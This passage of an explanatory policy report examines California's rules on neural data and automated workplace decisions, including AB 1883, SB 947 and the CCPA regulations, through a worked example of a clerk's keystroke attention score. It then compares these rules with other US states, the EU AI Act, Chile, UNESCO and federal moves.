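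The obvious compromise would be a bill requiring customers' permission before a company sells their brain data, an idea both groups of opponents raised. The Network Advertising Initiative asked for such a rule and acknowledged that California is behind most other states with general privacy laws, which already require consent for sensitive data. The Chamber wrote only that it was still considering whether this would resolve its concerns.

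Consumer Reports has less reason to accept the compromise than it would have a few years ago. Its *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* calls the veto "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers" and lists six states that have banned or heavily restricted such sales. The group plans to work with lawmakers again in the next session.

### Companies that use the data themselves

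Nita Farahany objected that a sales ban would make no difference to a giant such as Meta, and as a reading of AB 1542, that is correct. The bill restricted only selling and sharing, which both involve passing data to a third party. A company with its own advertising business doesn't need to do that. For example, a mattress maker can pay the company to show an advertisement to people who sleep badly, and the company can pick those people from its own records without giving the mattress maker any names.

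The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group for advertisers, made the same point to Newsom, writing that the largest companies "would largely remain unaffected." Its members compete with those companies for advertising money, so it had an interest in saying so. But the bill's text supports the point, and an advocate for mental privacy made it too, though such advocates and advertising groups rarely agree on what a bill would do.

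The CCPA puts some limits on a large company's own use of the data. If Meta began to infer its customers' moods from wristband signals, it would lose the exception for data that isn't used to infer characteristics. Customers could then invoke the right to limit, which would stop Meta from choosing advertisements that way. CalPrivacy could also argue that people who buy a wristband to control their glasses don't reasonably expect its signals to be used for advertising. Both protections are weaker than a ban, because the first requires customers to make a request and the second requires CalPrivacy to win its argument.

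Farahany's point is less persuasive as a reason to reject a ban on selling the data. The harms that Consumer Reports lists, such as stalking and identity theft, become more likely as more strangers get the data, and a ban would reduce the number of strangers who have it even if Meta changed nothing. A ban would do little to stop a company from using what it knows about a customer's mood to sell them things.

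She suggested that a ban might settle the business model of small companies, but it could do so only for those the CCPA covers. Under AB 1542, the startup that sold 40,000 headbands at $300 could have kept selling its customers' recordings. A large company that wanted brain data could also have bought the startup along with its recordings.

To meet Farahany's objection, a rule would have to limit what a company does with neural data after collecting it, whether or not the company shares the data. SB 44 came closer to that than AB 1542 did, but only for brain-computer interfaces, and only if companies could not include advertising in their original purpose for collecting the data.

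## Meeting the rules on automated decisions and risk assessments

AB 1883 lets employers score workers' attention from their keystrokes, and the CCPA's limits on selling data don't affect what an employer does with the score. CalPrivacy's regulations on automated decisions, which employers must follow from 1 January 2027, apply when a score determines who gets promoted or dismissed. SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1883, adds rules for discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027.

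### What counts as an automated decision

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as any technology that works on personal information and takes the place of a human decision, wholly or substantially. A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must:

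1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

A manager who approves a ranked list without opening anyone's file fails the second test, so the business is still using ADMT. The definition of ADMT doesn't mention AI, but the California Privacy Protection Agency confirmed in its replies to public comments that the term includes AI used in this way. It also includes a spreadsheet that replaces a human decision.

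The duties apply only to *significant decisions*, those that result in someone getting or being refused financial services, housing, education, healthcare or work. At work, this covers hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, termination, pay and the assignment of tasks to employees. It also covers opportunities for independent contractors, whom AB 1883 leaves out.

The California Privacy Protection Agency first planned a wider rule. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a manager treats as a "key factor". CalChamber (2025), the state's Chamber of Commerce, argued in its comments that people should be able to opt out only of decisions made without human involvement. The final definition is close to what CalChamber wanted.

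### Notice, opt-out and explanation

A business must first give people **notice** of the ADMT, either before or when it collects their data. If it already holds the data for another reason, it must tell them before using the data for the decision. The notice must give the specific purpose, so "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also explain what kinds of personal information affect the output, how the business uses the output, and how it will make the decision for people who opt out. The business can leave out trade secrets.

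People can then **opt out**, and the business has 15 business days to stop using the ADMT on someone who does so after it has started. It can refuse an opt-out only in these situations:

- it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who considers their evidence and can overturn the decision;
- it uses the ADMT solely to judge whether an applicant can do the job, for a hiring decision;
- it uses the ADMT solely to assign work or set pay.

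ADMT used for hiring, work assignments or pay must also work for the business's purpose and not discriminate unlawfully. The regulations set no accuracy threshold, but an employer that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces would struggle to show that its software works, given the evidence on facial expressions. The requirement matters for applicants because AB 1883's emotion ban probably doesn't cover them.

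Neither the hiring exception nor the exception for work and pay covers promotion or dismissal, so an employer that lets software make those decisions must offer either an opt-out or a human appeal.

Finally, people can ask for an **explanation**. The business must tell them why it used the ADMT, how the software processed their information, what output it produced about them, and how that output affected the decision. If the business plans to use the same output for another significant decision, it must explain that too.

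### The risk assessment

In a risk assessment, a business examines in writing whether a use of personal information does more harm than good. Several activities trigger one, including selling or sharing personal information and using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision. Two other triggers matter most for brain data and monitoring at work.

Processing sensitive personal information, including neural data, generally requires a risk assessment. Employers don't need one for routine tasks such as payroll, benefits or legally required accommodations for disabled workers. A covered company that sells sleep headbands needs one even if it never sells a recording. The maker of a wristband that only turns muscle signals into commands could argue that it doesn't need one under the CCPA's exception for data that isn't used to infer characteristics.

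An employer also needs a risk assessment if it uses automated processing to infer things such as performance, reliability, health or behavior from *systematic observation* of workers or applicants, which the regulations define as methodical and regular, or continuous, observation. Their examples include video recording and location tracking. Keystroke logging isn't among them, but software that logs keystrokes all day plainly fits the definition. The requirement applies no matter who makes the final decision, so it also covers a score that a manager only consults.

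The assessment must cover:

- the specific purpose, which can't be something as general as "to improve our services";
- the kinds of data, and the minimum the business needs;
- how it will collect and use the data, how long it will keep them, how many people they concern, and who will receive them;
- for ADMT, the logic, its assumptions and limitations, and how the output will affect the decision;
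- the benefits, and the harms to people's privacy, such as discrimination, coercion, lost income or anxiety;
- the safeguards, whether the business will go ahead, and who supplied the information and approved the assessment.

Under the regulations, the goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when its risks outweigh its benefits. But the business itself weighs them, and it has an interest in the result. A company that sells ADMT to an employer must at least give the employer any facts it has that are needed for the employer's assessment.

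A business generally has to complete the risk assessment before it starts the activity. It must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a new purpose. Existing activities have later deadlines, according to Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
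| 1 January 2026 | New activities on the list need an assessment before they start |
| 1 January 2027 | ADMT duties begin, including for systems already in use |
| 1 July 2027 | SB 947 begins |
| 31 December 2027 | Assessments due for activities that began before 2026 and continued |
| 1 April 2028 | First filing with CalPrivacy, for assessments done in 2026 and 2027 |

The filing contains much less than the assessment. A business reports how many assessments it did, for which activities, and which categories of personal information they involved. An executive signs the filing under penalty of perjury. CalPrivacy could learn from the filing that a company processes neural data, but not what the company does with the data.

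CalPrivacy or the Attorney General can demand the full risk assessment report, which the business must send within 30 days. Even that report may leave out the most important part, the benefits and harms. The regulations require a business to "identify" these, but to "identify and document in a risk assessment report" almost everything else. Their definition of the report also omits them. A cautious business would write them down anyway, because it must document its assessment and would otherwise have trouble proving that it weighed the benefits against the harms.

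### What SB 947 adds

SB 947 regulates automated decision systems, which it defines more broadly than CalPrivacy defines ADMT. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers systems that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that *assists* or replaces human judgment and materially affects people.

An employer can't rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. The employer can't use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

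When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must also give them a separate written notice. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used.

The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026) describes a March version that required an independent investigation even when a score only assisted a decision. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that by June the bill still required the investigation, but applied only where an employer relied primarily on the system. The enacted text requires only corroboration. Xinhua reported that the California Chamber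 of Commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and possible penalties.

SB 947 doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* found that SB 7, the vetoed 2025 bill, also gave no clear guidance on how to distinguish the two terms.

The law also partly restores two protections that AB 1883 lost in July. Employers can't use an automated decision system to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability. They also can't use one to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights." Because of the word "and", an employer that only predicts which stores will unionize probably doesn't break this rule until it acts against someone.

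The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The bill's last section sets a start date of 1 July 2027, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives the same date.

### An attention score, from promotion to dismissal

Suppose a private billing company, large enough for the CCPA to cover it, installs software on its clerks' computers in February 2027. The software measures typing speed, pauses and switches between windows, and gives each clerk an attention score from 0 to 100. The company promotes the five clerks with the highest scores in March and dismisses the ten with the lowest in September.

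Rosa, one of the clerks, scores 41. She spends half her day on the phone with customers, and the software counts every call as a long pause.

The company needs a risk assessment before it installs the software, because it will infer performance from continuous observation and use ADMT for promotions. In an honest assessment, the company would list phone calls as a limitation of the score and consider whether the software needs to record what clerks type or only when they type. If the log captures private messages, the company is also processing sensitive information, since the CCPA protects the contents of messages not meant for the business.

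The company must also tell the clerks in advance that the score will decide who gets promoted. Rosa can then opt out, and the company has to consider her some other way, perhaps by interview. If the company offers a human appeal instead of an opt-out, she can bring her phone records to a reviewer with the power to change the result. She can also ask for an explanation, which should show that long pauses lowered her score. SB 947's rules on human review and notice don't apply yet, and they wouldn't help her with a promotion if they did.

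By September the rules apply. The company can't dismiss Rosa on the score alone, so it asks a supervisor to corroborate the score. The supervisor opens the keystroke log, sees the long pauses and confirms it. The company could argue that this satisfies SB 947, which allows corroboration from the same data that produced the output. Rosa would reply that the score was misleading, but the law bars its use for that reason only if the supervisor, as reviewer, concluded that it was misleading.

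CalPrivacy's test is stricter here. The supervisor never looked at Rosa's phone records, which were plainly relevant, so the supervisor's role did not count as human involvement and the company used ADMT to dismiss her. The company therefore owed her notice that the score could lead to her dismissal, and a way to opt out or appeal. One notice in February could have covered both uses. The regulations include a similar example, in which an employer sends a single notice about productivity software that it will use both to assign work and to decide whom to demote.

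The company should also have updated its risk assessment before the dismissals, because a wrong score does more harm when someone loses a job over it than when they miss a promotion.

| Duty | Promotion by score alone | Dismissal after a check of the log only | Dismissal mainly on the score, after a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | No |
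| Opt-out or human appeal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation of the score on request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human corroboration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written notice with the decision | No | Yes | Yes |

Under SB 947, if the Labor Commissioner brings a case and someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer would have to prove that it followed the law or didn't rely primarily on the score. "Deactivation" usually means cutting off a gig worker's access to an app, and the word appears nowhere else in the final text. The employer could argue that this burden doesn't apply to an ordinary dismissal, but a court would probably treat "deactivation" as a drafting slip, because the same sentence later mentions termination.

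**If the score came from EEG**, the company would break the law just by collecting the data. From 1 January 2027, AB 1883 bans it from using an AI tool to collect neural data. The dispute over the safety sentence wouldn't help the company, because choosing team leaders has nothing to do with safety. A notice, an opt-out, a risk assessment or a careful supervisor wouldn't make the collection lawful either.

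Old recordings are an exception. If the company had recorded clerks' EEG in 2026 and computed attention scores from the files in 2027, it would be collecting no new EEG data, and attention probably isn't an emotional state. CalPrivacy's rules and SB 947 would then apply to the EEG score much as they do to the keystroke score.

### Where the rules leave gaps

**Small firms** below the CCPA's thresholds don't have to follow CalPrivacy's regulations. SB 947 covers employers of any size, so a billing company with 20 clerks and $3 million in revenue couldn't dismiss Rosa on her score alone. But it could refuse to promote her on that basis without telling her that the score existed.

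**Public employers** are also outside the CCPA. SB 947 covers state and local government, but it covers the University of California only if the university's governing board agrees. AB 1883 has no such condition, so the university can't use AI tools to collect employees' EEG data even if the board never accepts SB 947.

**Advisory scores** are the largest gap. A manager who reads Rosa's score, looks through her file and then decides against promoting her has made a human decision under CalPrivacy's rules, even if the score was the deciding factor. The company doesn't have to give her notice, an opt-out or an explanation under the ADMT rules. The 2024 draft would have covered this case because the score was a key factor. SB 947 has a similar gap for dismissals if the employer can show that the score was only one reason among several.

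A purely formal approval shouldn't be enough to avoid the ADMT rules. A manager who approves 60 recommendations in 15 minutes spends an average of 15 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to analyze it. But the regulations set no minimum time and don't specifically require a log of each review, so CalPrivacy might have to reconstruct what the manager did from computer records and interviews. Rosa could find the score by requesting a copy of her personal information, but she would first have to suspect that it existed.

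## Comparing California's rules with those of other governments

Five other US states have passed laws that give neural data special protection. These laws rely mainly on consent, so a company may collect brain recordings from customers who agree. Unlike AB 1883, none of these laws forbids employers to collect them. The European Union has banned inferring emotion at work but has not banned employers from collecting brain data.

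| Law | Basic rule | Employees | Sale of neural data | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1883, from 1 January 2027 | Ban on collecting it with AI tools | Protected | Not covered | Labor Commissioner, prosecutors, probably employees through PAGA | $500 |
| California, CCPA | Allowed until the person objects | Protected at covered businesses | Allowed until the person opts out | CalPrivacy, Attorney General | $2,663, or $7,988 if intentional |
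| Colorado, HB 24-1058 | Consent | Excluded | With consent | Attorney general, district attorneys | $20,000 |
| Connecticut, SB 1295 | Consent | Excluded | With consent | Attorney general | $5,000 if willful |
| Montana, SB 163 | Consent | No workplace rule | With consent | Attorney general | $2,500, plus customers' losses |
| Delaware, HB 380, from 1 January 2027 | Consent and necessity | Mostly excluded | Only if strictly necessary for a product the customer asked for, and with consent | State Department of Justice | $10,000 if willful |
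| Vermont, S.71, from 1 January 2028 | Consent and necessity | Excluded | With consent | Attorney general | $10,000 |

### Asking first

A headband maker in California can collect and sell recordings until customers object. Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) explains that Connecticut requires opt-in consent before a company processes neural data. This helps customers who never read privacy policies, because their silence doesn't count as consent. Montana also requires consent, but headband makers may not have to follow its rule because of the gap in coverage described earlier.

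Under Vermont's law, even a company that has consent can process neural data only if that is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which it collected the data, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). For example, a meditation app couldn't collect EEG for meditation and later license it to a drug company. The rule is similar to California's failed SB 44 and has the same weakness, since a company might list advertising among its purposes from the start. Cooley considers it an open question whether that would be legal and tells companies to get advice before trying it. Training an AI model on the EEG to improve the same meditation app is easier to defend, though the law doesn't settle that either.

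The laws also differ in how they treat small companies. Unlike the CCPA, Vermont's law has no revenue test. It applies to anyone who processes the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers a year, but Vermont has only about 650,000 residents, so a small company can still fall below that threshold. The startup in the earlier example sold the recordings of 30,000 Californians without being covered by the CCPA. If the same share of Vermonters bought its headband, it would have about 500 customers there, and Vermont's law wouldn't cover it either. Connecticut's law would, because it applies to any business that processes sensitive data, however little.

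Delaware became the newest of the group when Governor Matt Meyer signed HB 380 on 2 September 2026. Its threshold of 10,000 consumers is higher than the thresholds Connecticut and Vermont set for brain data, although Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) calls it the lowest in the nation.

Delaware's rule on sales deserves more attention from anyone who wants to revive AB 1542. A company can sell sensitive data only if the disclosure is strictly necessary for a product or service the customer asked for. It must also give clear notice, get consent and keep a record of the consent for five years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. In the earlier example, Elena's "yes" to the setup screen could make the sale to advertisers lawful in Colorado or Connecticut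 if the request was properly worded, but not in Delaware, because the sale isn't necessary to score her sleep. Delaware has banned most of the sales that AB 1542 was aimed at, but a customer can still have a recording sent to a paid sleep coach.

### Workers outside California

Most of these laws don't protect people at work. The Vermont General Assembly's *House Proposal of Amendment S. 71* excludes anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context" from its definition of a consumer. Colorado and Connecticut have similar exclusions. If a driver in Denver buys an EEG headband, the maker must get the driver's consent before processing the data, but if the driver's employer provides the same headband, Colorado's neural data rules don't protect the driver from the employer.

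A national trucking company therefore can't assume that following the strictest consumer law makes it compliant everywhere. In California, it has to stop using the headbands whatever its drivers sign, unless a court adopts the broad reading of AB 1883's safety sentence. Elsewhere, it needs to check employment law. The federal Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, restricts medical examinations of employees, and an EEG reading might count as one. According to LexBlog, Connecticut's SB 5, another 2026 law, has provisions on AI in employment.

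Delaware's rules apply to employment in one respect. Before a company gives a third party a "report" containing personal data for use in a decision about a job, the two must sign a contract. The contract must require that the person be told of any adverse decision, given a description of the data behind it, and allowed to request human review. Exceptions apply, such as when review isn't technically feasible. A firm that scored truckers' alertness and supplied the scores to fleets for hiring decisions would therefore have new duties, but a fleet that used its own headbands and kept the scores probably wouldn't, because it wouldn't be giving a report to a third party.

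### What happened to the 2026 bills

Illinois came closest to proposing a California-style rule for employers. Illinois General Assembly's *SB2994* (2026) would have added brain data to the state's genetic privacy law, and it differs from AB 1883 in ways a drafter could use. The bill would have applied whether or not a tool used AI. It would have barred employers from requiring neurotechnology as a condition of employment, offering pay or benefits for using it, or basing decisions about a worker on the data. It also covered job applicants, whom AB 1883 probably doesn't cover.

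The Illinois measure also allowed some voluntary use. An employer could have run a wellness program with brain sensors if workers authorized it in writing, only the worker and a licensed health professional saw individual results, the employer received only aggregate results, and workers who declined were not penalized. AB 1883 has no such exception. The Illinois approach removes much of the pressure that makes consent at work doubtful, though colleagues would still notice who had declined.

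The remedies also differed widely. Under the Illinois bill, anyone harmed could have sued and recovered $2,500 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those were greater. The Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), an AI-written news article, describes damages of "up to $15,000", but under the bill that sum is the minimum for a proven intentional violation. A company that intentionally violated the law once with each of 200 drivers would have faced at least $3 million in damages. Under AB 1883, the maximum for the same 200 drivers is $100,000 if penalties are counted by employee.

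That bill died in committee, and so did most of the others:

| Bill | What it proposed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 2994 | Limits on employers, insurers and sellers of neurotechnology | Died in committee |
| Illinois HB 5179 | Consent before a company stores or transfers neural data | Failed in committee, 3 votes to 14 |
| Illinois HB 2984, from 2025 | Adding neural data to the biometric privacy law | Sent back to the Rules Committee in March |
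| Virginia HB 654 | Consent, by treating neural data as biometric data | Dead |
| Alabama HB 263 | Consent before health and fitness apps share or market with neural data | Passed the House, then lapsed |
| New York data broker provisions | Registration and deletion duties for data brokers | Apparently not enacted |
| Vermont H.814 | Neural rights, consent and a right to sue | Enacted without any of its duties |
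| Vermont S.71 | Consent and limits on purpose | Enacted, in force from 2028 |

The Illinois Senate sent SB 2994 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (LegiScan, *IL SB2994*, 2026). Illinois's HB 5179 would have let people sue when a company unlawfully transferred their neural data, with presumed damages of at least $10,000. The House civil judiciary committee rejected it by a wide margin on 26 March (Illinois General Assembly, *House Committee Roll Call*, 2026). In Virginia, a subcommittee voted 7 to 3 on 4 February to set HB 654 aside (VPAP, *HB654*, 2026).

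Alabama's bill originally covered any business that held neural data. Lawmakers narrowed it to health and fitness apps, and the House passed it on 26 February. BillTrack50's *AL HB263* (2026) lists no action after 11 March, when the bill was waiting on the calendar, and the session ended on 9 April. The bill would have given app operators 45 days to fix a violation before they faced a penalty of up to $3,000.

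New York's position is less clear. Its neural data provisions were part of a proposed Data Broker Accountability Act inside two large budget bills, A 10008 and S 9008. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* doesn't include New York in its list of states with data broker registries, which suggests that the proposal was cut from the budget. A separate registration bill, S 9088, passed the Senate on 3 June. The Assembly sent it to a committee the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 9088* (2026), and lawmakers adjourned that week.

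CalMatters's August article on neurotechnology prematurely counted Vermont among the states that already protect brain data. The original version of H.814, the first of the state's two laws, would have banned using a brain-computer interface to steer people without their awareness and let those people sue. The final version recognizes a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but imposes no duties on companies. Its only practical result is a report from the state's AI advisory council, due by 15 January 2027. S.71, the second law, does impose duties, but they begin a year after the report is due, and until mid-2029 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

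### Europe's ban on inferring emotion

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies both to companies that put such systems on the market and to employers that use them. AB 1883 regulates only employers, so a vendor can still advertise emotion scores in California, while the employers that buy them bear the legal risk.

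The two laws differ most in the kinds of evidence they cover. The EU ban doesn't mention biometric data, which the Act defines as data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. But the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system requires such data, and the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines apply the same requirement to the ban. Under that interpretation, the ban covers software that infers an employee's emotions from their voice or how they type, but not software that infers them from the wording of a chat message. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the ban has no such requirement.

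The Act's introductory text also separates emotions, such as anger, shame or satisfaction, from physical states, such as pain and fatigue. It excludes, for example, systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers. The EEG fatigue headband therefore falls outside the EU ban but is probably illegal in California, while the opposite is true of the frustrated chat message.

| Use at work | AB 1883 | EU ban |
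|---|---|---|
| EEG headband that detects drivers' fatigue | Probably illegal | Not covered |
| EEG earbuds that score concentration | Illegal | Probably not covered |
| Software that scores call-center agents' mood from their voices | Illegal | Illegal, with a narrow allowance for training |
| Software that marks employees' messages "frustrated" | Illegal | Not covered, on the Commission's reading |
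| Video interviews that score applicants' enthusiasm | Probably not covered | Illegal |
| Software that judges only customers' mood | Unclear | Not covered |

Even when a use is "not covered", a European employer must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which requires a legal basis for processing personal data and sets stricter conditions for health data. European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer processing their data. An employer would need to show why it had to record drivers' brain activity when, for example, shorter shifts would be enough.

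The EU's safety exception is plainer than the sentence in AB 1883, because it clearly allows a use that the ban would otherwise cover. The Commission reads "safety" narrowly, as protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to justify emotion software that looks for thieves. The medical exception doesn't cover monitoring staff for stress or burnout, a common selling point for wellness products. A truck camera that detects road rage has a reasonable chance of qualifying as a safety tool in Europe, but in California it would be lawful only on the weaker reading of AB 1883.

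The Commission is more lenient about training. Its guidelines accept emotion software that helps a call-center agent practice, if the results never reach human resources staff and can't affect the agent's assessment or promotion. The Act's text contains no such exception. The exception would also be hard to police, since supervisors at the call centers in Bryan's example received reports on which agents needed the most coaching.

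Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. National authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but there is no widely known case of an employer being fined for inferring emotion. The nearest precedent is from 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, over AI that analyzed the emotions of customer service callers. The authority was able to do this under ordinary data protection law, without a special ban.

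Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, includes some of the protections that AB 1883 lost in the California Senate. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It protects people who work through apps, including genuine contractors. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, predict whether workers will organize or bargain collectively, or infer traits such as religion or disability. Bryan's original bill would have banned much the same inferences for all workers. The directive covers only platforms, but it shows that a legislature can write such a rule without outlawing security cameras or email.

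### Chile, UNESCO and Canada

Chile is the only country where a top court has ruled against a seller of consumer brain sensors. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought Emotiv's Insight headset and found that the company kept his recordings but wouldn't let him export them unless he paid for a better account. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It held that the company needed his specific consent to use the recordings for research, even in anonymized form, and told health and customs authorities to review the device.

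That ruling binds Emotiv in its dealings with Girardi. Chilean judgments don't formally bind courts in later cases, and this one has no force in California, where Emotiv is based. The court's reasoning still goes further than the CCPA, which lets a company use properly anonymized data without asking for consent.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using the technology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so workers can't sue under it, but member governments are expected to consider it and report on what they have done. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, which reduces this already mild pressure on the US government.

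CalMatters reports that Canada "moved to protect the brain data of its citizens" in February 2026. The article names no statute, regulation or enforcing agency, so it isn't evidence that Canadian companies have a new legal duty.

### Washington

Congress hasn't passed a neural data law either. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study neural data and recommend rules, but it wouldn't require anything of headband makers. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

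The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include misuse of neural data. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, adds that the agency's rule on breaches of health data probably applies as well. But the FTC has to prove unfairness or deception case by case. It would be much easier to act against a company that sold recordings after promising not to than against one that disclosed the sale in its privacy policy. Medical devices are also regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, not the FTC.

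Federal action could also weaken California's rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it before voting on the bill on 1 July (Route Fifty, *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices*, 2025). In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous, and called for a federal bill to override them.

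Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can cancel a state statute, so an executive order can't. Anyone suing to block AB 1883 would probably argue that it burdens commerce between states. That argument looks weak, because the law regulates how employers treat employees in California and doesn't stop anyone from selling brain-sensing headbands in Nevada.

An act of Congress is the greater danger to these laws, especially to AB 1883. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told Route Fifty that the early state laws were meant to protect neural data itself, not to regulate the AI that might use it. SB 1223 fits that description because it applies whether or not a company uses AI. AB 1883 partly fit it until July 2026, when lawmakers limited both of its bans to AI tools. The 2025 House text would have exempted laws that treat AI and other technology alike,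 so a law that bans an AI headband but permits the same headband without AI probably would not have qualified.

Trump's order listed subjects that the proposed federal bill should leave to the states. The list included child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but not employment. If Congress followed the list, California could perhaps still apply the ban to its own agencies but not to private employers.
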